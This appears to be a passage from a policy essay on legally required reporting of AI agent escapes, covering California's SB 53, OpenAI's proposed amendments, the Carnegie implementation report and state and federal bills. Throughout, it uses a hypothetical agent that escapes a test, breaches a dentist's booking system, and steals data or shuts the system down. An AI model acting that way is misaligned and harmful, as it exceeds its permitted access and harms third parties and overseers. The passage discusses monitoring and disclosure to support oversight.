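The location of the test is the weakest basis for a state to require reports. Uber needed trucks to move its test cars to Arizona, but an AI developer can move a test to another state by renting different servers. Location is also a poor guide to who is in danger, since an agent that gets onto the internet from a test in Texas is no more dangerous to Texans than to anyone else.

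Companies can't move their offices and staff as easily, so the country where the developer is based is a better choice to receive reports of escapes that affect nobody. If an escape harms someone, that person's government has a strong claim to know. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. But Alder may not know at first where the harm occurred. The dentist works in Lyon, the booking system may run on a server in Dublin, and some of the patients may live in Switzerland.

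A law could use both bases. The developer would report every breach to its home authority, which would pass the report on once it was clear who had been harmed. Existing American laws leave some of this open. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that SB 53 doesn't expressly apply only to companies based in California. New York's act requires some connection between the model and the state.

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

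On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to Constantin. It asked for monitoring during training and evaluation and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. In the passage that Chen quotes, it did not ask for reports of the monitoring results.

A developer could therefore comply with the proposed amendment by recording every escape and reporting only those that already counted as critical safety incidents. Monitoring would still help get those incidents reported, because SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that monitors its agents discovers more of them.

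The proposal also covers only conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It would cover an agent that stole the dentist's appointment list, but perhaps not one that shut down the booking system without reading anything.

OpenAI went further on 9 September. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that monitoring "must be connected to clear disclosure requirements". Lehane wants developers to give affected parties prompt written notice when a model in development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security without permission. This would apply only if the model also materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information, so this version would cover the shutdown.

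Under this proposal, the dentist would receive a letter, but the regulator would not be notified. The letter would be useful because the dentist could warn the patients and fix the vulnerability. But a hundred victims who each received a letter wouldn't know about one another, and only an authority that saw all the letters would notice the pattern. Lehane also supports federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents" but says OpenAI is still working out which ones. He says OpenAI had already advocated in California for notifying victims.

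OpenAI may gain from stricter rules. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, as saying the costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards have required "substantial engineering work" and a lot of computing power. Kimura adds that the protections may still be necessary.

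His objection applies more to monitoring than to reporting, which takes little work for a company that already knows what happened. The objection's strength also depends on who has to comply. Lehane wants federal safety requirements to cover only the few well-funded frontier labs, and SB 53's computing threshold already excludes most start-ups.

Accounts differ on how much of a reversal this was. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI calls it a change of emphasis, because the company's letter to Governor Newsom that August didn't mention the bill by name. According to Transformer, Lehane asked the state in that letter to treat developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's code of practice. This would not necessarily have reduced reporting, since the code defines reportable incidents more broadly than California does.

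### The Carnegie report

*Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November 2026, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Singer and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also list how to triage that information among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

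Both recommendations are compatible with a duty to report near misses, but neither requires one, because a state could collect much more information about serious incidents and still define those incidents by the harm they cause. The emphasis on triage makes sense under any reporting trigger, because an office that receives Alder's ten breach reports needs to see quickly that one involves a stranger's data.

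Several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the answer.

| Contributor | Role in the report | Employer at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Chen | Writer | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Writer | Anthropic |
| Stephen Clare | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Writer | Coefficient Giving |
| Marta Ziosi | Writer | Ada Lovelace Institute |
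| Dean Ball | Adviser | OpenAI |

The other writers work at Carnegie, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research groups GovAI and Transluce. The report discloses the moves and says that Chen, Cuéllar, Phillips-Robins and Ball finished their work on it before they moved.

One writer, Chen, now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and another works for Anthropic, which has to file them. These jobs aren't a strong reason to distrust the advice, since Anthropic gains nothing obvious from having to tell the state more. Chen's move also suggests that California is hiring people who understand the subject, which partly answers the worry about a weak office.

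### What legislators have proposed and enacted

The sponsors of the three state laws have not jointly called for a duty to report near misses. On 4 September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a pact about the pace of development, with independent checks. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said the pact would not replace legislation. It would be voluntary and the companies would negotiate its terms, so it might or might not include reporting.

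California did pass new AI laws that autumn. OpenAI endorsed four bills that the legislature had approved, and AI Central reports that Newsom signed two of them within days. One was SB 813, and the other was presumably AB 1405, since the bills' sponsors had designed the two to work together. Their announcement, EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, describes voluntary safety standards combined with a registry of independent auditors and mentions no duty to report incidents. The other two bills that OpenAI endorsed concern children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

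No amendment like the one OpenAI requested appears to have passed. The company made its request only ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August. In late October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting. All three use the narrow definition. Michigan and Massachusetts also have bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups with the three laws because they focus on published safety frameworks.

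The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsor's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would override. The post warns that the bill does not make the override conditional on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down those duties, the state laws could stay blocked with nothing in their place.

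OpenAI's federal plan could also make the narrow definition permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the plan as writing the three states' laws into federal law and then preventing states from making their own. Unless Congress widened the definition, harmless escapes would go unreported nationwide, and no state could try a wider rule. Lehane has said that aligning the laws shouldn't mean freezing them, which allows for a wider definition but doesn't promise one.

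The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for a federal reporting duty. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in both parties may support mandatory incident reporting to Congress. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Congress would also have to decide who reads the reports, because its members are even less equipped than a state emergency office to examine an agent's logs.
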